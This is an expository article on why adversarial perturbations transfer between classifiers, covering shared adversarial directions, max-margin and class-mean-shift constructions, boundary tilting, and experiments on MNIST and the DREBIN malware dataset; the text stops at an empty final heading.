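# Shared adversarial directions and similar decision boundaries: the geometry of why attacks transfer between classifiers

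## Decision boundaries, small perturbations and transfer between models

A classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to an input, such as a digit to a scanned image, or "malicious" or "benign" to a phone app. Researchers train a classifier by adjusting its internal numbers until its labels match those of a large set of examples. A trained classifier can be very accurate on ordinary inputs and still mislabel an adversarial example, which is an input that someone has altered slightly to produce a wrong label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, could make adversarial examples for every network they studied. Some of the altered images also misled other networks, even ones trained on entirely different examples.

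An attack transfers when an alteration computed on only one model also fools another. According to geometric explanations, this happens because models trained for the same task are vulnerable to changes in some of the same directions and have decision boundaries that lie close together.

### Inputs as points

A handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset is a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels, each with a value from 0 (black) to 1 (white). These 784 values are the image's features, and together they make the image a point in a space with 784 dimensions. A classifier divides that space into regions and gives every point in a region the same label. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the label switches. If there were only two features, the boundary would be a line or a curve. Nobody can picture it in 784 dimensions, but lengths and angles follow the same rules there.

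An adversarial perturbation is a small vector added to a correctly classified input that makes the classifier give a wrong label. Two measures of its size are standard. The l2 norm is the vector's straight-line length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each feature. The l-infinity norm is the size of the largest change in any one feature. If a perturbation changes two pixels by 0.3 and −0.4 and leaves the rest unchanged, its l2 norm is 0.5 and its l-infinity norm is 0.4.

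When there are many features, a perturbation's l2 norm can be much larger than its l-infinity norm. A change of 0.1 in every pixel of an MNIST digit has an l-infinity norm of 0.1 but an l2 norm of 2.8, because the square root of 784 is 28. Turning one pixel from black to white has a norm of 1 in both. So a budget (ε, epsilon), the largest perturbation allowed, means little unless the norm is specified. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) often uses an l2 budget of 5 on MNIST, which is enough to change all 784 pixels by about 0.18.

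An adversarial direction is one in which moving an input far enough makes the classifier mislabel it. This is a looser notion than an adversarial perturbation because it sets no limit on how far the input moves.

### Four kinds of classifier

Logistic regression computes a score f(x) = w·x + b, which is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and converts it into a probability. Its decision boundary, where the score is zero, is flat (a hyperplane) and perpendicular to the weight vector w.

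The linear support vector machine (SVM) has a flat boundary of the same form, but training places it as far as possible from the nearest examples of either class. Other SVMs allow curved boundaries.

A quadratic classifier also gives weights to products of pairs of features. Tramèr and colleagues use the form f(x) = xᵀAx + b, where A is a symmetric matrix with a weight for each pair. The boundary can curve, and the score can depend on whether two pixels have the same sign, which is impossible with a linear score.

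A neural network passes the input through a series of layers, each of which takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. The last layer is a linear classifier on the features that the earlier layers compute. All four kinds of model therefore have the form f(x) = w·φ(x) + b, where φ maps the raw input to features. In a linear model φ leaves the input unchanged, in a quadratic model it computes the products of pixel values, and in a network it is every layer but the last.

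### The gradient and the one-step attack

Training changes a model's weights to lower a loss, J(x, y), a number that is high when the model gives little probability to the correct label y. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and change the input to raise the loss. To choose that change, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇J, which has one entry per pixel giving the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel's value increases.

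Close to the input, the loss after a perturbation r is roughly J(x) + r·∇J. This is the first-order approximation: it treats the loss as linear, so that the gradient alone determines which moves do harm. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, work out the best single step under this approximation. With an l2 budget the step follows the gradient itself:

x* = x + ε · ∇J / ‖∇J‖₂

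With an l-infinity budget there is no reason to hold back on any pixel, so each one moves by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇J)

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the sign version as the fast gradient sign method. The version without the sign is usually called the fast gradient method. For two pixels with gradient (3, −4) and a budget of 0.1, the l2 step is (0.06, −0.08) and raises the estimated loss by 0.5. The l-infinity step is (0.1, −0.1) and raises it by 0.7, but its straight-line length is greater, about 0.14.

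For logistic regression, the sign step is exactly the most damaging perturbation the l-infinity budget allows, because the gradient always points along w or directly against it. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to distinguish 3s from 7s in MNIST. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of digits altered with an l-infinity budget of 0.25.

Small changes to many features can add up to a large change in a linear classifier's score. If there are n features and the weights have an average size m, changing each feature by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by ε·m·n. With 784 pixels, an average weight of 0.1 and ε = 0.25, the shift is 19.6. Random noise of the same size usually shifts the score much less, because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. Szegedy and colleagues added noise so heavy (a standard deviation of 1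 per pixel) that people could hardly read the digits, yet the model still labelled about half of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of around 0.06 reduced the accuracy of the attacked model to zero.

Networks are not linear, and researchers dispute how well the linear picture fits them. At the same budget of 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack fooled one type of network, called maxout, on 89.4% of digits, which they took as evidence that networks behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this premise directly by computing where a network's output changes slope along a straight line. It found that inputs and their fast-gradient counterparts lay in different linear pieces of the function, and that the network was markedly less linear in the gradient direction than in a random one. The attack still works,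 but a result derived from the gradient alone is a prediction that has to be checked by running the network on the perturbed inputs.

### Transfer and how to count it

An attacker computes a perturbation on the source model, also called a surrogate or substitute, and then tries it on the target model. The transfer rate is the share of perturbations fooling the source that also fool the target.

Tramèr and colleagues calculate the transfer rate using only inputs that both models classify correctly and whose perturbed versions fool the source. Suppose both models are right on 970 of 1,000 digits, an attack fools the source on 900 of those, and 630 of the 900 also fool the target. The transfer rate is 630 out of 900, or 70%. Their appendix describes the figure as the target's "accuracy", but the reported values, such as 95% for the fast gradient method between two MNIST networks, are the share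 of these inputs that fooled the target.

Other measures are less strict. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) calls the fooling rate the most popular metric. This rate also divides by the number of examples that fool the source, but its definition does not exclude inputs that the target would have got wrong anyway. Earlier papers often give only the target's error on all altered inputs. Figures from different papers are therefore not always comparable, especially when the target is inaccurate even on unaltered inputs.

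Transfer matters in practice because it lets an attacker target a model without access to it. An attacker who cannot see a model's weights cannot compute its gradient, but can train a substitute for the same task and attack that instead. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, describe this scenario for malware and spam filters. The attacker gathers data similar to the target's, labels it by querying the target where possible, and trains the substitute on it.

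Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, used a transfer attack against MNIST classifiers that Amazon's and Google's commercial services had trained and hosted. With 800 queries to each and a logistic regression substitute, they produced images that the Amazon model misclassified 96.19% of the time and the Google model 88.94%. These rates include errors the models would have made without the attack, but the Amazon model misclassified nearly 8% of clean digits, which is small compared with its error rate under attack.

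The same paper showed that adversarial examples also transfer between classifiers other than neural networks. It covered neural networks, logistic regression, SVMs, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers (which label an input by the most similar training examples), all trained on MNIST, and tested each one's adversarial examples on the others. An SVM misclassified 91.43% of the examples made for logistic regression, and a decision tree misclassified 87.42% of them.

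Transfer rates varied widely, though. The neural network misclassified between 0.82% and about 12% of the adversarial examples made on other kinds of model, depending on the source model. Part of this variation comes from the set-up, since the perturbations made on the decision tree were roughly a tenth the size of the rest. Even so, by 2016 researchers had to explain both why adversarial examples transfer between very different methods and why transfer rates differ so much.

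### MNIST and DREBIN

Much of the geometric work uses MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of the digits 0 to 9. Researchers often restrict it to two digits, such as 3 and 7, so that there is only one decision boundary to study. MNIST is small enough to use with nearly any learning method, and a person can easily check that a perturbed 3 is still a 3.

For the DREBIN dataset, Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014), in *Drebin*, recorded which of some 545,000 features were present in each of 123,453 Android applications and 5,560 malware samples. The features include the permissions an app requests, the system functions it calls and the network addresses in its code. Each app is represented as a list of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each feature it has, such as requesting permission to send text messages. A linear SVM trained on these lists detected 94% of the malware,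 with false alarms on 1% of harmless apps. Tramèr and colleagues use a reduced version with 1,000 features and equal numbers of malicious and benign apps, on which their models reach over 94% accuracy.

DREBIN's features are binary, so a perturbation can only flip them. Any valid change therefore has an l-infinity norm of 1, and its size is better measured by the number of flips (ten flips have an l2 norm of about 3.2). It is also harder to check that a change is harmless to the label, because a person can't just look at the result as they can with a digit. An altered feature list might describe a program that no longer runs or no longer does harm, and Tramèr and colleagues did not verify that all their altered apps kept their original character. DREBIN is valuable here mainly because it is so unlike image data, which makes a regularity that appears in both datasets less likely to be a quirk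 of pixels.

### Shared directions, close boundaries and successful attacks

Discussions of transfer often conflate three claims that can be true or false separately. The first is that two models share adversarial directions, meaning that a long enough move in one of these directions gives a wrong label on both. Tramèr and colleagues, for instance, estimate that two MNIST networks share about 25 mutually perpendicular adversarial directions around a typical input. The second is that the models' decision boundaries are close, so that a move in a given direction crosses both at nearly the same distance. The third is that particular perturbations computed on one model, at a particular budget, also give wrong labels on the other.

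Two linear models can share an adversarial direction even when their decision boundaries are very different. If an input lies at distance 1 from a linear model's boundary, moving at an angle θ to the shortest path reaches the boundary after a distance of 1/cos θ. Suppose the source's best direction makes an angle of about 78 degrees with the target's, so that the cosine is 0.2 and the two boundaries are close to perpendicular. Moving in the source's best direction still fools the target, but only with a step longer than 5.

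Demontis and colleagues derive a general first-order estimate of how much an l2 attack raises the target's loss. The increase is the product of the perturbation budget, the size of the target's gradient, and the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients. An attack can therefore transfer between models with poorly aligned gradients if the target's gradient or the budget is large enough.

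An attack can fail to transfer even when the two models' boundaries are close. If the source's boundary lies at distance 2.00 from an input along some direction and the target's lies at 2.05, a perturbation of length 2.01 in that direction fools the source but not the target. Attacks that look for the smallest possible perturbation stop at a point like this, just past the source's boundary.

Szegedy and colleagues computed near-minimal perturbations on one MNIST network and tried them on two others. A network with different layer sizes, trained on the same half of the data, misclassified 26.2% of the altered images. A network trained on the other half misclassified 5.9%, not far above its ordinary error rate of 2.1%. When they lengthened the perturbations in the same directions, from an average l2 norm of about 1.7 to 2.8, the error rates rose to 98% and 43%. Random noise of the greater length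 caused errors on fewer than 3% of images, so length alone cannot explain the increase. Many of the directions were already adversarial for the other networks, but the shorter perturbations didn't reach those networks' decision boundaries. A low transfer rate at one perturbation size is therefore weak evidence against shared directions.

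## Directions that fool every accurate linear classifier

For two linear classifiers, the input's distance from each decision boundary and the angle between the boundaries are enough to calculate whether an attack transfers from one to the other.

### Two flat boundaries

Suppose an input lies at distance d₁ from the source model's boundary and d₂ from the target's. Let n₁ and n₂ be the unit normals pointing from the input towards each boundary, and let θ be the angle between them. A perturbation r reaches the source's boundary when r·n₁ = d₁ and the target's when r·n₂ = d₂.

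The shortest attack on the source moves along n₁, at an angle θ to the shortest path to the target's boundary, so it reaches that boundary only at length

t = d₂ / cos θ

If cos θ is zero, the input moves parallel to the target's boundary, and if cos θ is negative, it moves away from the boundary. In either case the attack never transfers, however large the perturbation.

An attacker who knows both models can look for the shortest perturbation that reaches both boundaries. When d₁ = d₂ = d, it bisects the angle between the normals and has length

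d / cos(θ/2)

To cross two boundaries that are each a distance d away, a perturbation r must satisfy r·(n₁ + n₂) ≥ 2d, where n₁ and n₂ are the unit normals pointing toward the boundaries. If the angle between the normals is θ, then n₁ + n₂ has length 2cos(θ/2), so r must have length at least d/cos(θ/2). Moving along the compromise direction n₁ + n₂ achieves this minimum. When the normals are 60 degrees apart, the minimum is 1.15d, while moving along n₁ alone takes 2d to reach the second boundary. At 90 degrees, the minimum is 1.41d, and moving along n₁ never reaches the second boundary.

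Two linear classifiers can both be accurate and still have attacks that don't transfer between them. Consider a dataset with one positive example at (1, 0) and one negative example at (−1, 0), and two linear classifiers whose boundaries pass through the origin and whose weight vectors point at +80 and −80 degrees to the horizontal axis. Both classifiers label both points correctly, but both are fragile because the point (1, 0) lies only cos 80° = 0.17 from each boundary. The attack on the first classifier moves this point down and slightly left, and the attack on the second moves it up and slightly left. The weight vectors are 160 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.94, so each attack moves the point away from the other classifier's boundary and doesn't transfer at any length. The shortest perturbation that reaches both boundaries has length 0.174/cos 80° = 1 and moves the point to the origin,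 where the boundaries cross.

That perturbation also moves the input halfway to the negative example, where its true label is uncertain. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) addresses this problem by comparing a linear classifier with a true rule that is also linear. An altered input is adversarial only while it stays on the correct side of the true boundary. In the notation above, with the true rule as the second boundary, a move along n₁ fools the classifier at d₁ but changes the true label only at d₂/cos θ. A wide enough angle therefore allows adversarial examples even when the classifier's boundary is farther from the input than the true one.

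In *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025) study sets of models that are all nearly as accurate as the best one. They prove that an l2 attack on the best linear model lowers another model's score for the correct label by the attack budget times the gradient size times the cosine. This is Demontis and colleagues' first-order estimate, which is exact here because the score is linear. Turning the other model's boundary away from the attacked model's therefore reduces the drop, but shifting it parallel to itself does not. They propose that a defender who detects an attack should switch to an equally accurate model that behaves differently. In their tests on small decision trees, the trees whose predictions differed most from the attacked tree's also kept the most accuracy under attack.

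### The max-margin direction

Switching classifiers protects against an attack computed for one particular model, but not against every adversarial direction, because some directions are adversarial for all linear classifiers that fit the training data. Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018) proved that such directions exist and constructed one in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*.

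Suppose N training points xᵢ have labels yᵢ of +1 or −1, and at least one linear classifier labels them all correctly. Such a classifier is called a separator. It predicts the sign of w·x + b, where w is scaled to length 1 so that w·x + b is the signed distance from x to the boundary. A separator's margin γ is the distance from its boundary to the nearest training point. The max-margin classifier, also known as the hard-margin SVM, is the separator with the largest margin. Its weight vector is w* and its margin is γ*.

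Theorem 4 of the paper states that −yw* is an adversarial direction for every separator and every training point x with label y. The attack moves positive examples along −w* and negative examples along w*.

The proof starts from a standard fact about SVMs, which is that w* is a combination of the training points:

w* = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, with every αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0

Only the points nearest the max-margin boundary, the support vectors, have a positive αᵢ. Now take any separator, with weights w, constant b and margin γ:

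w·w* = Σ αᵢyᵢ(w·xᵢ) = Σ αᵢyᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ γ Σ αᵢ > 0

The first step substitutes the formula for w*. The second adds b·Σ αᵢyᵢ, which is zero. The third holds because every training point lies on the correct side of the boundary, at least γ away from it. So w·w* is positive. Moving x a distance c along −yw* changes y(w·x + b) to y(w·x + b) − c(w·w*). This decreases as c grows and eventually becomes negative, so the separator mislabels x.

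Charles and colleagues leave their bounds in terms of the sum Σ αᵢ, but they are easier to read in terms of margins. Apply the argument to the max-margin classifier itself. Its support vectors all lie at exactly γ*, so the inequality becomes an equality, 1 = w*·w* = γ* Σ αᵢ, and the sum is 1/γ*. Since w and w* both have length 1, their inner product is the cosine of the angle between them, and

cos θ ≥ γ / γ*

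A separator with half the largest possible margin therefore lies within 60 degrees of w*. If two separators each have more than 71% of the largest margin, both lie within 45 degrees of w*, so the angle between them is less than 90 degrees. The best attack on each then transfers to the other if it is long enough. As a separator's margin shrinks, it can come arbitrarily close to being perpendicular to w*. In the 80-degree example, γ* is 1 and γ is 0.17, and the bound gives exactly 80 degrees.

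The bound also implies that a point at distance d from a separator's boundary reaches it after moving at most d·γ*/γ along the max-margin direction. For the training point nearest to that boundary, d equals γ, so the limit is γ*. A perturbation slightly longer than γ* along this direction therefore makes any separator misclassify at least one training point.

All separators share the adversarial direction, but no single length works for every separator and every training point, contrary to what Charles and colleagues say. If we add a second positive example at (1, 5) to the tiny dataset, the max-margin direction is still horizontal and γ* is still 1. A separator through the origin with its weight vector at 89 degrees labels all three points correctly. The point (1, 0) reaches this separator's boundary after moving 1 to the left, but (1, 5) has to move about 287. That distance grows without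 limit as the weight vector turns towards 90 degrees.

Many directions besides the max-margin direction are shared. The positive examples' coefficients and the negative examples' coefficients each add up to 1/(2γ*), so w* is proportional to the difference between a weighted average of positive examples and a weighted average of negative ones. Every separator gives the first average a higher score than the second. The same is true of any positive example paired with any negative one, and of the two class means, so all of these differences are shared directions too. The direction w* is special because it runs along the shortest line between the set of all weighted averages of positive examples and the corresponding set for negative examples.

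The result also holds with more than two labels. A linear digit classifier computes one score per digit and picks the highest. The score for 3 minus the score for 7 is also a linear function, and it separates the 3s from the 7s whenever the classifier labels them all correctly. Moving any 3 in the training set far enough along the max-margin direction from the 3s toward the 7s therefore makes its score for 7 exceed its score for 3. The classifier then mislabels it, though possibly as a third digit whose score is higher still.

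### Classifiers trained on different data

Theorem 4 requires that the classifiers fit the same training set without a single error. Theorem 7 of the paper drops both requirements. It concerns two linear classifiers without constant terms, trained by any method on separate samples of n points from the same distribution. No input is longer than R. The theorem makes three assumptions about the results of training:

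- Neither weight vector is longer than B.
- The two training processes are independent, so one model's successes on its own sample carry no information about the other's.
- Each model is right and confident, meaning y(w·x) ≥ 1, on at least a share 1 − ρ of its own sample.

With probability at least 1 − 4/n², there is then a set S of training points whose max-margin direction is adversarial for both classifiers at every point in S. From each of the two samples, S contains at least this many points:

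(1 − 2ρ)n − 2BR√n − 4√(n ln n)

With n = 10,000 and ρ = 0.05, the first term is 9,000 and the last is 1,214. If BR = 5, the middle term is 1,000, and the theorem guarantees a shared direction for at least 6,786 of the 10,000 points in each sample. If BR = 45, the middle term is 9,000 and the total is −1,214, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The total reaches zero at a BR of about 39.

The product BR measures how close the boundary comes to the data. To give a score of at least 1 to a point at distance γ from the boundary, the weight vector must have length at least 1/γ. A BR of 5 therefore allows a boundary whose distance from most points is a fifth of the data's radius, while a BR of 45 allows a distance of only a forty-fifth. Larger samples help because the middle term grows only with the square root of n. With 60,000 points, the guarantee holds until BR reaches about 100.

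Two models can share an adversarial direction even when the guarantee is empty. The proof uses probability only to show that each classifier is right on most of the other's sample, and then applies Theorem 4 to the points that both get right. Anyone who has the two models can count those points instead. If each model correctly labels 98% of the pooled data, both are right on at least 96% of it, and they share an adversarial direction at all of those points, whatever the value of BR. With either method, however, the bound on distance can be very loose, because S can include points that are barely on the correct side of a boundary, which makes the margins on S tiny.

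### Networks with one convex region

A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A linear classifier has two convex regions, one on each side of the boundary. Charles and colleagues show that one convex region is enough for a shared direction to exist, so their result also covers some neural networks.

Their networks have two layers and compute

f(x) = Σ vⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

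where no output weight vⱼ is negative. The function max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero, is called a ReLU. The network gives the label +1 when f(x) reaches a positive threshold, and −1 otherwise. Each term in the sum is flat on one side of a line and rises steadily on the other, which makes it a convex function. A sum of such functions is also convex, so the inputs with values below the threshold form a convex region.

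Let p be any training example labeled −1 and q any example labeled +1. The direction q − p is adversarial for every network of this kind that fits the training data, at every input the network correctly labels −1, including inputs outside the training set. This is because the convex region is what remains after cutting space along many flat boundaries, and at least one of these boundaries has p on the inside and q on the outside. Moving any input in the region in the direction q − p brings it closer to that boundary at a constant rate, so it eventually crosses the boundary and leaves the region.

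This direction also fools linear classifiers, because their −1 region is convex too. The max-margin direction, however, does not always fool a network. The paper's example has positive points at (−1, 1) and (1, 1) and a negative point at (0, −1), so w* points straight up. The network printed in the appendix gives all three points the same label, but the claim can be illustrated with a simpler network, f(x) = max(0, x₁) + max(0, −x₁), which assigns the label +1 when f exceeds ½. Its −1 region is a vertical strip of width 1 centred on the vertical axis. The point (0, −1) stays inside the strip however far up it moves, so the max-margin direction never fools the network. The difference between the class means also points straight up, so it fails too. Moving in the direction (1, 2), from the negative point towards one of the positive ones, fools both models. The input reaches the edge of the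 strip and the max-margin boundary at the same point, (0.5, 0), after a distance of 1.12.

The restriction on output weights is severe because ordinary training produces both positive and negative output weights, and neither region then has to be convex. Even for the networks it covers, the theorem applies only to inputs labeled −1. It does not rule out accurate models whose adversarial examples fail to transfer, and Tramèr and colleagues built such models from an XOR pattern.

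### The MNIST experiment

Charles and colleagues also measured transfer between ordinary models. They trained 50 neural networks and 50 linear SVMs on MNIST, each on 10,000 images chosen at random from 60,000, so any two training sets shared about a sixth of their images. For each model, they perturbed 1,000 test images by repeating the gradient step 40 times, with l-infinity budgets from 0.01 to 0.40. At each budget, this gave 50,000 adversarial examples from the SVMs and 50,000 from the networks, and they added 50,000 random perturbations.

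Examples made for one SVM often fooled other SVMs. Examples made for the networks fooled the SVMs less often, but still much more often than random noise did. The networks were vulnerable to examples made for other networks, but examples made for the SVMs fooled them only slightly more often than noise did. Papernot and colleagues had found a similar asymmetry, in which a neural network resisted most examples made for other kinds of model.

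The pattern agrees with the one-way result for convex regions, but it is weak evidence for that explanation. The networks were deeper than the theorem allows, and the attacks followed each model's gradient, not the directions constructed in the theorems. A network that needs larger perturbations than an SVM would produce the same asymmetry, and Charles and colleagues note that models with more capacity seem to resist attacks better. The experiment reports accuracy on all perturbed images, without separating the ones that fooled their source model, so it doesn't give transfer rates.

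### Why accurate classifiers tilt

The bound cos θ ≥ γ/γ* allows a separator to be almost perpendicular to the max-margin direction, but it does not explain why training would produce one. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, offer the explanation that a boundary can tilt, with almost no loss of accuracy, along directions in which the data hardly vary.

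The deviation angle δ of a linear classifier is the angle between its weight vector and that of the nearest centroid classifier, which assigns an input to the class whose mean is closer. If the linear classifier's boundary passes through the midpoint between two class means a distance D apart, each mean lies (D/2)·cos δ from the boundary. As δ approaches 90 degrees, the boundary comes arbitrarily close to both means.

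Accuracy can survive this because a feature that is almost constant across the data adds almost the same amount to every input's score, even when its weight is enormous. An attacker is free to change that feature, and a small change then has a large effect. For normally distributed data, Tanay and Griffin calculate the share of inputs that change label when the boundary tilts from angle θ₁ to θ₂:

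(1/π) · [arctan(s·tan θ₂) − arctan(s·tan θ₁)]

Here s is the data's standard deviation in the direction of the tilt, divided by its standard deviation in the direction the classifier originally used. With s = 0.001, tilting from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of inputs. If the class means differ only in the original direction, the same tilt cuts the means' distance from the boundary to about a sixth of its starting value. Tilting from 9 to 89 degrees changes 1.8% of labels and cuts that distance to less than a fiftieth of its starting value.

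To test whether real training tilts the boundary this way, Tanay and Griffin trained linear SVMs to distinguish 3s from 7s in MNIST at seven levels of regularisation. Regularisation penalises large weights, which limits how far training can adjust the boundary to fit a few unusual examples. The deviation angle was about 4 degrees at the strongest level and about 83 at the weakest. Test error was lowest at the middle level. With weaker regularisation, training error fell towards zero while test error rose, and the weight vector relied more on low-variance directions. Strong tilting was therefore a form of overfitting in this experiment.

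A linear classifier can have good test accuracy and still have a large deviation angle. When each pixel was first rescaled to have the same variance, the SVM's test error was only 1.2%, but its deviation angle was about 86 degrees. The rescaling had amplified pixels at the edge of the image that almost never change, so an attacker could alter the label without touching the digit. PCA whitening, a stronger form of rescaling, gave a test error of 1.5% and adversarial perturbations about 10⁻¹⁸ long. That length is partly an artefact of rounding errors, which created tiny variations in directions that should have had none.

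The max-margin classifier can itself be badly tilted. In another test by Tanay and Griffin, the left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was black for one class and white for the other. They then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise. A regularised SVM deviated from the nearest centroid classifier by about 3 degrees, but the hard-margin SVM deviated by 87 degrees because it also had to separate the noise images. Theorem 4 applies, so every separator of that training set shares the tilted direction. A hard-margin SVM trained on a fresh sample, with different noise images, would presumably tilt in a different direction.

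These results also count against Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that small changes to many features add up to a large change in score. Tanay and Griffin object that the unperturbed image's score also grows with the number of features. When they enlarged the digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and retrained the SVM, the l2 perturbation needed to fool it on 99% of test digits grew from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to the image's width, and was just as visible as before. Adding dimensions did not make the classifier more fragile, which suggests that the boundary's orientation matters more than the number of features.

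For transfer, what matters is whether two models tilt in the same direction. Suppose the class means lie at distance 1 on either side of the origin, and two boundaries through the origin are each tilted by 80 degrees. Both are then 0.17 from each mean, but transfer between them depends on where they tilt:

| Directions of the two tilts | Cosine between weight vectors | Length at which the source's attack reaches the target's boundary | Shortest perturbation reaching both boundaries |
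|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Perpendicular | 0.03 | 5.76 | 0.24 |
| Opposite | −0.94 | Never | 1.00 |

Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so two models that tilt at random should resemble the middle row. An attack made for one model barely transfers to the other, but a perturbation only slightly longer can fool both.

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) describes a process that would produce such random tilts when the data lie in a flat, low-dimensional part of the input space. MNIST comes fairly close to this, since 153 suitably chosen dimensions out of 784 hold 95% of the variance. Training never changes a network's first-layer weights in directions perpendicular to the data, so the weights keep their random starting values in those directions.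 Melamed and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, adding up these leftover components with suitable signs gives a small perturbation that changes the label. The same perturbation works on many inputs, but a network with different starting values has different leftover components, so the proof gives no reason to expect the perturbation to transfer from one network to the other.

Slow training could instead tilt models in the same way. In *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) prove that logistic regression trained by gradient descent learns slowly along low-variance directions, because the step size has to be small enough for the high-variance ones. In their example, wing length distinguishes most birds from insects, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird, and only the beak tells the hummingbird apart from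 them. If training stops early, the classifier can be accurate while giving the beak too little weight, which leaves the boundary close to some of the data. The overfitted SVMs had the opposite problem, since they gave low-variance directions too much weight. The data's variances determine which features a model learns slowly, so two models trained on similar data should have boundaries tilted in similar ways. Haldar and colleagues did not test transfer, but they found that longer training made networks considerably more robust.

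### Shared directions within a budget

The main limit of the theorems by Charles and colleagues is that they concern directions, not perturbations of a fixed size. In the 80-degree example, an attacker limited to perturbations of length at most 0.5 can easily fool either model alone, and the models share an adversarial direction, as Theorem 4 guarantees. But a single perturbation must have length at least 1 to fool both.

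A budget also makes a joint attack harder to compute. In *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, Perdomo and Singer (2019) study an attacker who knows several linear classifiers but not which of them the defender will use. For a small, fixed number of models, an algorithm can find the best attack efficiently. When the number grows with the number of features, the problem becomes NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case efficiently. If some perturbation within the budget fools all the models, a gradient method can get close to the best attack. If none does, the attacker's best strategy is to choose at random among several perturbations that each fool some of the models.

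Stronger assumptions about the data can guarantee a shared perturbation that is also small. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) prove that one exists for two-layer ReLU networks, without the restriction to positive output weights. They assume that the data form k clusters in d dimensions, each with a single label. The cluster centres lie at distance √d from the origin and are nearly perpendicular to one another. The networks are trained by gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The theorem covers every network that gradient flow can converge to once it fits the training data well.

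A single vector is an adversarial direction for all of these networks on nearly all new inputs. It is the sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label (+1 or −1). If each class has a fixed share of the clusters, the perturbation needs a length of at most a constant times √(d/k). Clusters are around √d apart, so the perturbation is small by comparison when there are many clusters.

Robust networks exist for the same data. Frei and colleagues construct one in which each cluster has its own neuron, so that near a cluster the output is sensitive only to changes in that cluster's direction. Fooling this network takes a perturbation longer than √d/8. Training instead produces networks sensitive to the directions of all k clusters, much like a linear classifier, so small changes in each direction add up. With only a few clusters, √(d/k) is comparable to the distance between them, so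 the theorem no longer guarantees a small perturbation.

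## Shifting inputs along the difference between class means

An attacker who has labelled examples but no model at all can still compute a perturbation that fools many classifiers. Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the average inputs of the positive and negative classes, and let δ be half the difference between them:

δ = ½(μ₊ − μ₋)

The class-mean shift moves every input by the same length ε, positive examples along −δ and negative examples along δ:

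r = −ε · y · δ/‖δ‖

If the two classes are 3s and 7s, the shift adds a faint average 7 to every 3 and subtracts a faint average 3. Like the max-margin direction, δ is adversarial for every linear classifier that fits the training data without error. It is easier to compute than the max-margin direction, and its length gives an estimate of how far inputs have to move.

### The average distance to a linear boundary

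Suppose the two classes are equally common and a linear classifier, with a weight vector w of length 1, labels every input correctly. Each input x with label y = ±1 then lies at distance y(w·x + b) from the boundary. Averaging over both classes cancels b and leaves w·δ, where δ is half the difference between the class means. Since w·δ is at most ‖δ‖, the average distance from the inputs to the boundary is at most half the distance between the class means.

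Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved this limit and extended it to classifiers that make errors. If such a classifier's boundary passes through the origin, the limit rises to ‖δ‖ + 2MR, where M is the length of the longest input and R is the error rate.

Their limit applies to the shortest perturbation, which runs along w, so an attacker has to know the classifier to use that perturbation. Tramèr and colleagues adapt the argument to a shift along δ. Let Δ be the cosine of the angle between w and δ. A move along δ approaches the boundary Δ times as fast as a move along w, so the average distance to the boundary along δ is w·δ/Δ. This equals ‖δ‖, which does not depend on the boundary's tilt. In the 80-degree example, with points at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), each boundary lies 0.17 from the points, but the class-mean shift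 reaches it after a distance of 1, the same as for an untilted boundary.

For a classifier with errors, Tramèr and colleagues bound the average distance along δ by ‖δ‖ + 4MR/Δ. With an error rate M of 2%, inputs no longer than R = 10 and a cosine Δ of 0.5, the second term is 1.6. If the cosine is only 0.05, the term is 16 and the bound is too loose to be informative. The class-mean shift is therefore a reliable attack only when Δ is large compared with the error rate.

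The shift is also small only if the class means are close together, as they tend to be when the members of each class vary widely. Fawzi and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish 4s from 5s in MNIST, with each image slightly displaced and scaled to length 1. Images were on average 0.72 away from the nearest image of the other digit, but perturbations averaging 0.08 in length were enough to change a linear SVM's label. More flexible classifiers were more accurate and harder to fool. The linear SVM had a test error of 7%, while the best SVM with a curved boundary had 0.5% and needed perturbations of 0.32.

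### Pixels and learned features

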